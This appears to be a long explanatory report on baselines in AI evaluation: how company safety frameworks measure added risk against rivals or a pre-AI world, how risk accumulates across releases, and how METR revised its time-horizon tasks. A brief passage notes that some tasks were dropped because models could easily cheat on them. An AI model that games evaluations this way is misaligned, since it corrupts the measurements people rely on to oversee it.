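Suppose a rule allows a new model to add up to 5 points of risk over the best existing model, and six successive releases add 4 points each. All six pass, and the risk ends up 24 points above the pre-AI level. If the 5-point limit were measured from the pre-AI baseline instead, the second release would fail because it would bring the total to 8 points. In general, n releases under a limit of L points can add n × L points without breaking the rule.

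Alaga and Chen warn that every model can look safe when judged by the risk it adds, while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this practice with that of mature safety-critical industries, which mostly judge acceptability against a stable baseline.

A company that releases models often can also pass a post-AI rule more easily. A model that adds 12 points would fail the 5-point test, but the company could reach the same level, even unintentionally, through three versions that add 4 points each. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was already developing and deploying better models more often than ever.

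Small increases between models are also hard to detect. If evaluators give two models separate sets of 200 tasks and each model solves about half, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 10 percentage points, so a 4-point increase would usually not be statistically significant. If six successive models each improved by 4 points, evaluators could find no significant increase over the previous model every time, while a direct comparison of the sixth model with the pre-AI baseline would clearly show the 24-point increase.

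If the limit on added risk is a percentage, each release can add more risk than the last. If each release may add 10% to the risk of the best existing model, six releases raise it by 77%, and the sixth adds 1.6 times as much as the first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. Exponential growth requires a percentage limit or ever more frequent releases. If each release may add a fixed amount of risk and releases come at a steady pace, the growth is linear, but it still has no ceiling. The paper especially criticizes companies that would justify releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, by comparing it with their own previous one.

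A moving baseline drifts upwards if each new system is allowed a small increase in risk, but the rule doesn't have to allow any increase. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This is like a post-AI rule with L set to zero, so the total allowed increase after n steps is also zero.

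### Company policies

Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's. The other four rows follow the wording Williams and colleagues quoted in October 2025.

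| Company and version | What the company compares a model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools of 2021 for the biology threshold; rivals' models when setting safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023 for novel biological and chemical weapons; rivals' models in some release decisions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security, when setting security levels |
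| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, "such as internet search" |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline and a post-AI baseline at different steps of the same decision. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it helps novices create known biological or chemical threats meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example date for deciding which dangers to track, since it wants to track only those that people couldn't bring about with existing tools. A model that meets the "High" threshold therefore gets that label even if a rival already offers the same help.

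At the next step, when OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are good enough, its Safety Advisory Group takes into account the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had no such clause. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

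OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, after signs that its Astra model was nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If one company released such a model with weak safeguards, that model could become the baseline for every company whose policy refers to competitors.

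Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. Under its May 2025 policy, it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its commitment to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

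Zvi Mowshowitz's harsher reading of the change, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if somebody else released one first. The policy still requires Anthropic to explain and approve such decisions, though none of these requirements caps the risk. If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and what benefits it expects. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report.

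The same policy can also require stronger safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay its models until it can.

For capability thresholds, Anthropic still looks backwards. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons asks whether a well-funded team could do with the model what would otherwise require one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. (Its research-acceleration threshold now uses a baseline without significant AI help too, the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has observed under those conditions.)

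A 2023 baseline differs somewhat from OpenAI's 2021 baseline because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The difference may be small in biology, since GPT-4 gave little measurable help in OpenAI's early trial, but it would be larger in programming. Two companies could both claim to use a pre-AI baseline and still disagree about a model that is only slightly better than GPT-4.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether competitors adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that condition from the September version but kept a provision allowing it to adjust security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

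Meta's wording is the most permissive if taken literally. A model meets Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the threat scenario wouldn't occur without that model. If two companies each released a model sufficient for an attack, neither model would meet the threshold, even though either would if it were the only one, because the attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

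They also describe a legal parallel. A worker falls ill after a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions reject that argument and hold every operator liable.

Microsoft's wording clearly sets a post-AI baseline, at least for open-weight models. Amazon's wording could set either a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. If "existing tools" include chatbots, the baseline rises with every release. If the phrase means internet search, the baseline was close to pre-AI until search engines began showing AI-generated answers.

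### Reference models in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, uses a different kind of baseline. A company may assess a new model less extensively if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The company needs to know the reference model well, including its capabilities and safeguards, so its own older models are the easiest choice.

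The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has to find another or carry out the full assessment.

A reference model's assessment can go out of date even if the model itself hasn't changed. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and better software to put around them. A model that was safe when OpenAI assessed it may help attackers more a year later. OpenAI would then be comparing the new model with an outdated assessment of the old one.

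The comparison can also fail because a benchmark is saturated. If both models score 98% on a biology test, the new one passes even though it might be far more capable. And if a company compared each new model with the last one it had approved by comparison, negligible differences could add up like the 4-point steps above. It can avoid this by always comparing new models with one that had a full assessment, and by retesting that model with current methods.

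Williams and colleagues think the Code appears to permit comparing a new model with a competitor's open model for security measures, but find it less clear whether the Code permits this for other safeguards. Allowing the comparison for security makes sense, since guarding a model against theft achieves little if thieves can download an equally capable one.

### Whether stricter safeguards still help

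This is also the general argument for a post-AI baseline. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and an open-weight model gives each of them a 12% chance of success. A second company's model would give each of them a 12% chance without safeguards and a 2% chance with them. If everyone blocked by the second model moves to the first, about 12 attacks succeed whether or not the second model has safeguards. The safeguards then cost the company money and inconvenience legitimate users without making anyone safer.

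But the argument assumes that all 100 switch. If only 60 do, the expected number of successful attacks is:

with safeguards: 60 × 12% + 40 × 2% = 8

without safeguards: 100 × 12% = 12

The safeguards prevent a third of the attacks even though an equally capable model is freely available. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers will always know about the riskier model or be able to switch to it easily, since running an open model can take technical skill and computing power. A further condition is that two risky models together are no more useful to an attacker than one. They think this is unlikely, because models with different strengths can complement each other.

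For accidents, the number of users matters more than the number of attackers. If poorly safeguarded chatbots give seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million, a rival's chatbot with 50 million users harms 50 people. If a company with 200 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, it harms another 200 people whom the rival's chatbot would not have harmed.

The argument is weaker still for loss of control, where each developer may cause the same disaster independently. Let p be the chance that one developer causes it and q the chance that somebody else does. Then:

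marginal risk = p × (1 − q)

If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing the same disaster, the second adds 0.99 points to the total risk, nearly doubling it. If three developers each have a 50% chance, the total risk is 87.5%, but each developer's marginal risk is only 12.5 points, because the other two would probably have caused the disaster anyway. The three marginal risks add up to 37.5 points, so 50 points of the total are not included in any developer's marginal risk.

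A post-AI baseline therefore discounts a developer's risk most when the total risk is highest. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept of marginal risk on roughly these grounds, as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares developers to a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance every month of causing a pandemic. One estimate in the discussion puts a developer's marginal risk at only three to ten times lower than the total, since there are three to ten leading developers. This is about right when the risks are small, but in the example with three developers, the marginal risk is seven times lower. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the related worry that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

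### The trouble with measuring competitors

Even where the conditions hold, a company has to establish that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. If each judgement independently had an 80% chance of being right, there would be only about a 50% chance that all three were right.

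The 80 percent figure may be too high. Williams and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that can't determine this for its own model will struggle to do so for a competitor's, especially when the competitor keeps some safeguards secret.

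The errors also tend to go in one direction. A post-AI baseline uses the riskiest existing model, and when risk estimates are imprecise, the model that looks riskiest is often one whose risk has been overestimated. Suppose five models are equally risky and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. The highest estimate will be about 3.5 points too high on average, so a new model that truly adds 4 points would appear to add about half a point. This is regression to the mean again, but here the extreme value comes from a set of competing models instead of a run of months.

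Competition makes the problem worse, because a company under pressure to release has an incentive to believe that its rivals are careless. If one rival really is careless, it sets the standard for everyone else. Williams and colleagues distinguish this sudden race to the bottom from the gradual accumulation of small increases in risk, which, they report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called "risk creep". OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the other developer, but it could keep that promise while being only slightly more protective than the worst competitor.

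### What a fixed pre-AI date leaves out

A frozen baseline avoids this drift, but comparing against 2021 means counting other changes in the world since then as effects of the model.

Suppose a certain cyberattack succeeded 10% of the time with the tools of 2021 and succeeds 20% of the time with a new model. Measured against the frozen 2021 baseline, the increase is 10 points. But if ordinary hacking tools have improved so much that attackers without AI now succeed 18% of the time, AI accounts for only 2 of those points. Now suppose instead that defences have improved, so that attackers without AI would succeed 4% of the time today, and the model raises this to 10%. The frozen baseline shows no increase, although AI adds 6 points and cancels out the improvement in defences since 2021.

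The error is B_target − B_ref, so it can be positive, as in the first case (8 points), or negative, as in the second (−6 points). To measure what AI contributes now, evaluators need a third baseline, which is today's world without AI. "Pre-AI" can mean either this baseline or the actual world of 2021. Alaga and Chen define it as a baseline without modern AI systems, which fits both meanings, although their example of 2023-level technology suggests a past date.

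A baseline of today's world without AI is hard to create, for the same reasons that no-AI control groups are. A 2021 baseline is also hard to create, because an evaluator can forbid chatbots but can't give participants the internet of 2021. Trials run at the time can supply one, but only for the tasks they tested.

OpenAI avoids part of the problem in cybersecurity. One way a model can reach its High threshold is by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and what counts as reasonably hardened rises as defences improve. This is sensible for judging current danger, but a model could cross the threshold one year and a slightly better one fall short of it the next, so the High label alone can't show a trend.

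Total risk depends on the number of attackers as well as the tools they use. If twice as many people attempt an attack and each has the same chance of success as before, the expected number of successes doubles, but the results of a capability test stay the same. No choice of baseline can correct this, because capability tests do not measure how many people will attempt an attack.

### Reporting both figures and tracking the total

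Most of these problems come from using one number for two decisions. A company deciding whether to block certain questions needs to know what the block would achieve, given the models people can already use. A government deciding whether AI has made biological attacks too likely needs to know the increase since before AI. In the example with six releases, publishing "4 points over the best existing model, 24 over the pre-AI level" would give each the figure it needs.

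Comparing new models directly with the pre-AI baseline would also limit the error from biased estimates. If six evaluations each understate a model's improvement over the previous one by one point, the sum of their estimates is six points too low. A new comparison of the sixth model with the pre-AI baseline contains only one evaluation's error.

Anthropic already reports something like this. Its policy requires it to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk from everyone's models. In his review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz welcomed its coverage of both absolute and marginal risk, but found it odd that the report left cyberattacks out of its core threats. Any total built from such reports would be too low because it would miss the risks they leave out.

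A second figure matters only if somebody acts on it. If governments set a limit of 20 points above the pre-AI level and the first five releases used all 20, the sixth company could not release its model, even if that model were the safest of the six relative to its ability. Companies would therefore have a reason to release early, before the limit was reached. *CENTRY* proposes a risk budget with a limit for each component of an AI system, and an industry-wide version would need a similar way to divide the total between companies. No company can do that alone, and none has the information to do it, since each knows its own model far better than the others' models.

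Refusing the sixth release also leaves the risk at 20 points. To reduce it, companies would have to strengthen the safeguards on models already in use or withdraw those models. Alaga and Chen recommend preparing to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Companies can do this for models that run on their own servers, but mostly not for open-weight models, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. For open-weight models, companies therefore have to consider aggregate risk before the first release.

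## How to update a baseline and keep results comparable

A frozen baseline keeps results comparable over the years, but it becomes less representative of current conditions. Replacing it solves that problem, but gains over the new baseline can't be compared with gains over the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the same dilemma with AI tests. Models master a test soon after it appears, somebody writes a harder one, and the two sets of scores can't be combined to show a long-term trend.

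To keep results comparable, evaluators usually measure something both the old way and the new way, then use the difference to restate earlier results. The more of the old comparison they can repeat, the more reliable the restated results are.

### Repeating all or part of the comparison

Ideally, the evaluator runs the new system, today's comparison group and the old baseline condition at the same time, on the same tasks and with the same graders. Both gains then come from one experiment. This is easy if the old baseline is a program that still runs, such as a frozen version of Stockfish. It is often impossible with people, because nobody can recruit professionals as they were in 2023, and METR's developer trials show that few developers will now work as they did then.

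A cheaper option is to rerun a sample. If the old group attempted 300 tasks, a similar group can attempt 60 of them today. If the new score matches the old one within the margin of error, the evaluator can keep the old figure. Otherwise, the difference is an estimate of the drift. The 60 tasks should be chosen at random, because choosing tasks on which the old group did surprisingly badly would introduce regression to the mean.

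### The bridge calculation

A bridge study helps when both the test and the people taking it have changed. Either the same people take both versions of the test, as in the IQ study by Winter and colleagues, or the old and new groups do some of the same tasks.

Here is an invented example of the second kind. In 2024 an AI system solved 65% of a test and professionals solved 30%, a gain of 35 points. In 2026 the evaluator replaces most of the test but keeps 60 tasks, and on those, today's professionals score 12 points higher than the 2024 group did. Then:

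restated gain = old gain − shift on the common tasks = 35 − 12 = 23 points

The 2024 system is therefore 23 points ahead of today's professionals. For speed-ups, the evaluator multiplies instead of subtracting. If today's group needs 60% of the old group's time, a fivefold speed-up becomes threefold (5 × 0.6 = 3).

This works only if the common tasks resemble the rest of the old test. Suppose people improved by 20 points on hard tasks and 4 on easy ones. An even mix of hard and easy common tasks gives a shift of 12, but the right shift for a test where three quarters of the tasks are hard is 16. The evaluator also has to recruit, pay, time and mark both groups in the same way. Tasks whose solutions have since appeared online will exaggerate the shift, and tasks that the old group almost always solved will understate it, because a score of 95% can't rise by 12 points.

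The bridge adds its own sampling error. If the two errors are independent:

standard error of the restated gain = √(standard error of the old gain² + standard error of the shift²)

If the standard error is 3 points for the old gain and 4 for the shift, the restated gain has a standard error of 5 points. Restating the gain changes its 95% interval from 29 to 41 points to 13 to 33 points. Even getting the shift's standard error down to 4 points takes about 300 independent attempts in each group. If an evaluator restates twenty old results with the same bridge, any error in the shift affects all twenty equally, so averaging them doesn't reduce it.

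If every old task is also a common task, the old group's score drops out:

(Y − B_old) − (B_new − B_old) = Y − B_new

That is simply a new comparison with today's group, which is why repeating more of the old test is better.

### Borrowing old control data

Sometimes an evaluator can afford only a small new control group. A power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, combines it with the old data at reduced weight:

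updated estimate ∝ likelihood of the new data × (likelihood of the old data)^a × initial prior

The likelihood measures how well each possible success rate fits the data, and the initial prior is what the evaluator assumed before seeing any. The weight a runs from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which treats them as if they were new. At 0.2, each old attempt counts as a fifth of a new one. For a simple success rate and a weak initial prior, the result is roughly:

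estimate = (new successes + a × old successes) ÷ (new attempts + a × old attempts)

If 21 of 50 new attempts and 90 of 300 old ones succeeded, the weight makes a large difference:

| Weight of old data | Estimated baseline | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 7 points |
| 0.2 | 35% | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 32% | 2.5 points |

The smaller standard errors are reassuring only if the baseline hasn't drifted. If today's true rate is 42%, the estimate is about 6.5 points too low with a weight of 0.2 and about 10 points too low with full weight.

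In some versions of the method, the weight depends on how well the old and new data agree, but 50 attempts are too few to measure that agreement precisely. The 12-point difference here could still be chance. It is safer to choose the weight before collecting new data and to show the result for several other weights. If a widely used tool came out just after the old measurement, the old data should get a weight close to zero.

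### Bounds when nothing can be rerun

An evaluator who can't repeat anything can still work out what the old result would be under different amounts of drift:

lowest gain = old gain − highest plausible drift per year × age

highest gain = old gain − lowest plausible drift per year × age

If a gain of 35 points was measured two years ago and the baseline has since changed by between −1 and 8 points a year, the current gain is between 19 and 37 points. The baseline could fall if people get worse at working without AI. It also helps to calculate how fast the baseline would have to rise to erase the gain, which here is 17.5 points a year.

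The plausible range should come from remeasured baselines and reflect individual cases, not just their average. In the childhood cancer trials, for example, bounds based only on the average forecasting error would have been far too narrow for many individual trials.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's January 2026 revision of its time horizons is an example of these methods in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* explains that the original suite of 170 tasks was meant to put models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1 on one scale. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new version has 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. It also revised the human working time for 26 of the changed tasks. That leaves 102 tasks unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite.

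METR increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty about strong models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest, so the human baseline is weakest for the tasks that matter most for evaluating the newest models.

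METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models in the old version. It skipped some because their developers had withdrawn them, some because they would have needed different software, and some because they had never been near the frontier. These are the seven for which it listed both figures:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
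| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

All but one of the new figures are within the old confidence intervals, but the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old suite and 61 times as long on the new one, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

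The trend became steeper as a result:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (partly old data) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the change in the trend since 2023 as 20% faster progress. The doubling time fell by about 20%, from 165 to 131 days, but that makes growth 26% faster. The doubling time measured from 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running these models on the new suite. If their horizons would also have fallen on the new suite, the combined trend understates the rate of progress. They may not have fallen, since these models could do almost none of the longer tasks that METR added.

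*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, presents much faster progress as its main news, contrasting the old seven-month doubling time with growth of about tenfold a year. Most of that difference comes from looking at a later period. On the old suite, the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. The new version accounts only for the change from 109 days to 89.

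### Separating two changes made at once

METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To find out whether the move affected the results, it ran some models on both, which amounts to a small bridge study. For o3, METR had all four combinations:

| o3's horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
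| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Changing the software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing the tasks raised it by 23% under the old software and 53% under the new. The intervals around all four figures are wide, so random variation could explain some of these differences. Still, on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria, the old software. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the revisions. Readers could not have checked that conclusion from o3's original and revised horizons alone (94 and 119 minutes).

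METR kept versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon estimates separate by publishing the data for both and plotting them in different colours. Its web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, shows the two versions in separate charts and lists every update by date.

One of those updates, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake in how METR fitted its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

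horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is just h, but the 80% horizon also depends on β, the steepness of the curve. If a new fit raises β from 0.6 to 0.7 without changing h, the 80% horizon grows by 39% while the 50% horizon stays the same, so no single conversion factor can restate both. An evaluator who has kept the raw results can correct a mistake in the calculation by recalculating every old figure, without running new tests.

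### How stable the trend is

Some revisions seem to change growth rates less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human working times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's change of tasks had a larger effect on the trend since 2023, so the doubling time is less stable when the tasks change than when someone re-estimates how long people need. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

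The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In that 2-to-30-minute range, a tiny change in measured ability produces a large change in horizon. This may be why the GPT-4 figures moved so much, and it means a correction estimated from short tasks may not work for long ones. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons, especially when a benchmark gains longer tasks.

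### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new version nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks. That is more than twice the 12 hours METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 1.1 suite, but some of the difference could come from the change in tasks. Measuring the same models on both suites would show how much of it does, provided those models are weak enough for the old suite to measure and strong enough for the new one.

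Readers easily mix up the versions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time in the original plot at four months. METR's original figure was seven months, and four months is closer to version 1.1's trend since 2023.

The November update also includes open-ended tasks that no program can mark. METR staff judged AI-written designs for new evaluations and found none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The staff's judgement is the baseline here, and it can drift too, because graders who see better designs every month may become stricter without noticing. Mixing a few of last year's designs in with the new ones, without telling the graders which are which, would reveal such a shift.

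### Tests that renew their questions

Some tests replace their questions regularly, mainly to keep them out of training data. LiveBench, which launched in 2024, draws on recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles. SWE-rebench automatically collects programming tasks from GitHub and dates each task by the problem report behind it. A reader can compare that date with a model's release date and leave out any task the model might have seen. A newer task could still closely paraphrase an older one, though.

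Scores from different months are hard to compare because the questions may have become harder or easier:

change in score = change in ability + change in how easy the questions are

For example, one model might score 60% on the March questions and a newer one 63% on the September questions. If the older model scores only 55% on the September questions, the newer one is ahead by 8 points, not 3.

Replacing questions gradually also helps. LiveBench's creators originally planned to replace about a sixth of them each month. Neighbouring editions would share five sixths of their questions, but editions six months apart would share none and could be compared only through the editions in between. Errors accumulate across these comparisons. If each monthly comparison has an independent standard error of 1 point, a chain of six has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

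Retesting an old model doesn't update the human baseline. If people took only the March edition, their score on the September edition can't be inferred from the change in the model's score, because questions that are harder for AI models aren't necessarily harder for people.

### When to renew, and at what cost

An evaluator can decide in advance what will trigger a renewal:

- Age. The baseline is due for renewal when its expected drift exceeds the error that the decision can tolerate. At 7 points a year and a tolerance of 5, that takes about nine months.
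- New tools. Once most of the comparison group uses a tool that didn't exist at the last measurement, the evaluator should rerun a sample, whatever the baseline's age.
- Saturation. Work on new tasks has to start before the old ones run out. Version 1.1 was nearly saturated within weeks of its release, so METR would have needed to start on its successor before publishing it.
- Failed recruitment. If a fifth of the people invited refuse the old condition, the rest may no longer represent the group.

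The work needed to update a baseline depends mostly on whether it consists of models or people. METR has each model attempt every task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The runs could finish in a day, but breakdowns, repeats and checks for cheating extend an evaluation to at least one to two weeks. At that rate, remeasuring 14 models one after another would take 14 to 28 weeks, although familiar models should need less preparation.

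Human baselines are expensive to update. Having two people attempt each of the 26 long tasks that lack a measured human completion time would take at least 416 hours, or about $62,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first developer trial. Retesting people on a random sample of tasks every year is therefore more realistic than replacing the whole human baseline.

Companies retire old models, so an evaluator who waits until a new test is perfect may have no old models left to link its results to earlier ones. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks with its old software before those models became unavailable.

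### Who picks the new baseline

Every baseline update lets someone choose a favorable comparison group. A company that wants to advertise a model benefits from a weak human group, while in a safety evaluation it benefits from a strong control group, because the model then appears to add less risk. The choice can introduce bias even if every option is defensible. Among several equally good groups, the lowest-scoring one probably scored low partly by chance, so a company that picks it gains a few points without breaking any rule.

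Fixing the rule in advance removes most of this freedom. Before anyone tests the new model, the evaluator can write down who will be in the new group, how tasks will be selected, which old tasks will stay and how old results will be restated. The rule should also cover when the baseline is renewed, or a company could renew it only when that helps. Better still, someone outside the company could make these choices.

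A fixed rule can also work badly, for instance if it requires a tool that no longer exists. The evaluator then has to depart from it, but can limit abuse by running the old and new baselines side by side for at least one round and publishing the gain over each. If the new baseline adds 10 points to every model's lead, readers can see that the increase came from the change of baseline, not from a new model.

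## What evaluators should disclose and what they do disclose

A reader can judge a baseline only if the evaluator describes it. "The model scored 15 points higher than experts" leaves out nearly everything that determines whether 15 is the right number. Seven details would expose most of the errors that baselines cause:

| Detail | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| When the evaluator measured the baseline | People or rival systems have improved since then |
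| Who or what the evaluator measured, and how many | The group is too small or differs from the one in the claim |
| Which tools and how much time the group had | People worked under restrictions they wouldn't face in their jobs |
| What the evaluator paid for, and how hard people tried | The human score is too low because people rushed |
| Whether the evaluator reran the baseline or copied it | The two sides took different versions of the test |
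| Which other baselines the evaluator considered | The evaluator picked the most flattering one |
| How the result changes under those alternatives | The conclusion depends on the choice of baseline |

The identity of a baseline can be unclear even when it is a commercial AI model with a name and a version number. Anthropic's *System Card* of 1 September 2026 describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A rival model's lead over "Anthropic's model" in biology could therefore depend on which configuration the rival's developer tested.

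*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when safeguards flagged a prompt to the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who used the programming interface got a refusal instead, and could either retry the prompt on Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. Suppose the safeguards flag 10% of a test's tasks, and that Fable 5 solves 80% of the other tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 60% of the flagged ones. Fable 5 scores 80% if the evaluator leaves out the flagged tasks, 78% if Opus 4.8 answers them, and 72% if refusals count as failures. A rival that scores 75% beats Fable 5 only if refusals count as failures.

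The number of people tested matters especially when a model is compared with the best of them, because the top score tends to be higher in a larger group. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will typically score about 15 points above the average and the best of forty about 22. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model scored higher than any human expert on each of four tests of biological knowledge, which is a stronger result if more experts took the tests.

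Testing under alternative conditions can change a result even more. GPT-6 Astra, like the later GPT-6.2 Astra, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted to it (99.9%) than on the standard setup (62.7%), according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The article also reports that the model needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers, and readers need to know which setup that figure comes from.

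### A review of 115 human baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed research on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which deals with what conclusions a test score can support. From this they derived recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, and turned them into a checklist. They applied the checklist to 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

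Wei and colleagues found a lack of rigour and a lack of documentation, which are separate problems. An evaluator may have recruited the right experts and paid them well without reporting it, so poor documentation doesn't prove that the human score is wrong. But without that documentation, readers can't tell this evaluator from one who asked a few colleagues. Wei and colleagues published their data, so others can check how they applied the checklist.

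*STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the review for several recurring faults. Some samples are too small, and some reports claim that a model is "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. Evaluators also sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money. If they drop the longest questions rather than a random selection, and the longest questions are also the hardest, people take an easier test than the model, which makes the model look worse by comparison.

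The same standard includes an invented example of good reporting, in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. Even with 15 experts, an AI model that scored 70% could be better or worse than the average expert.

### What reporting standards require

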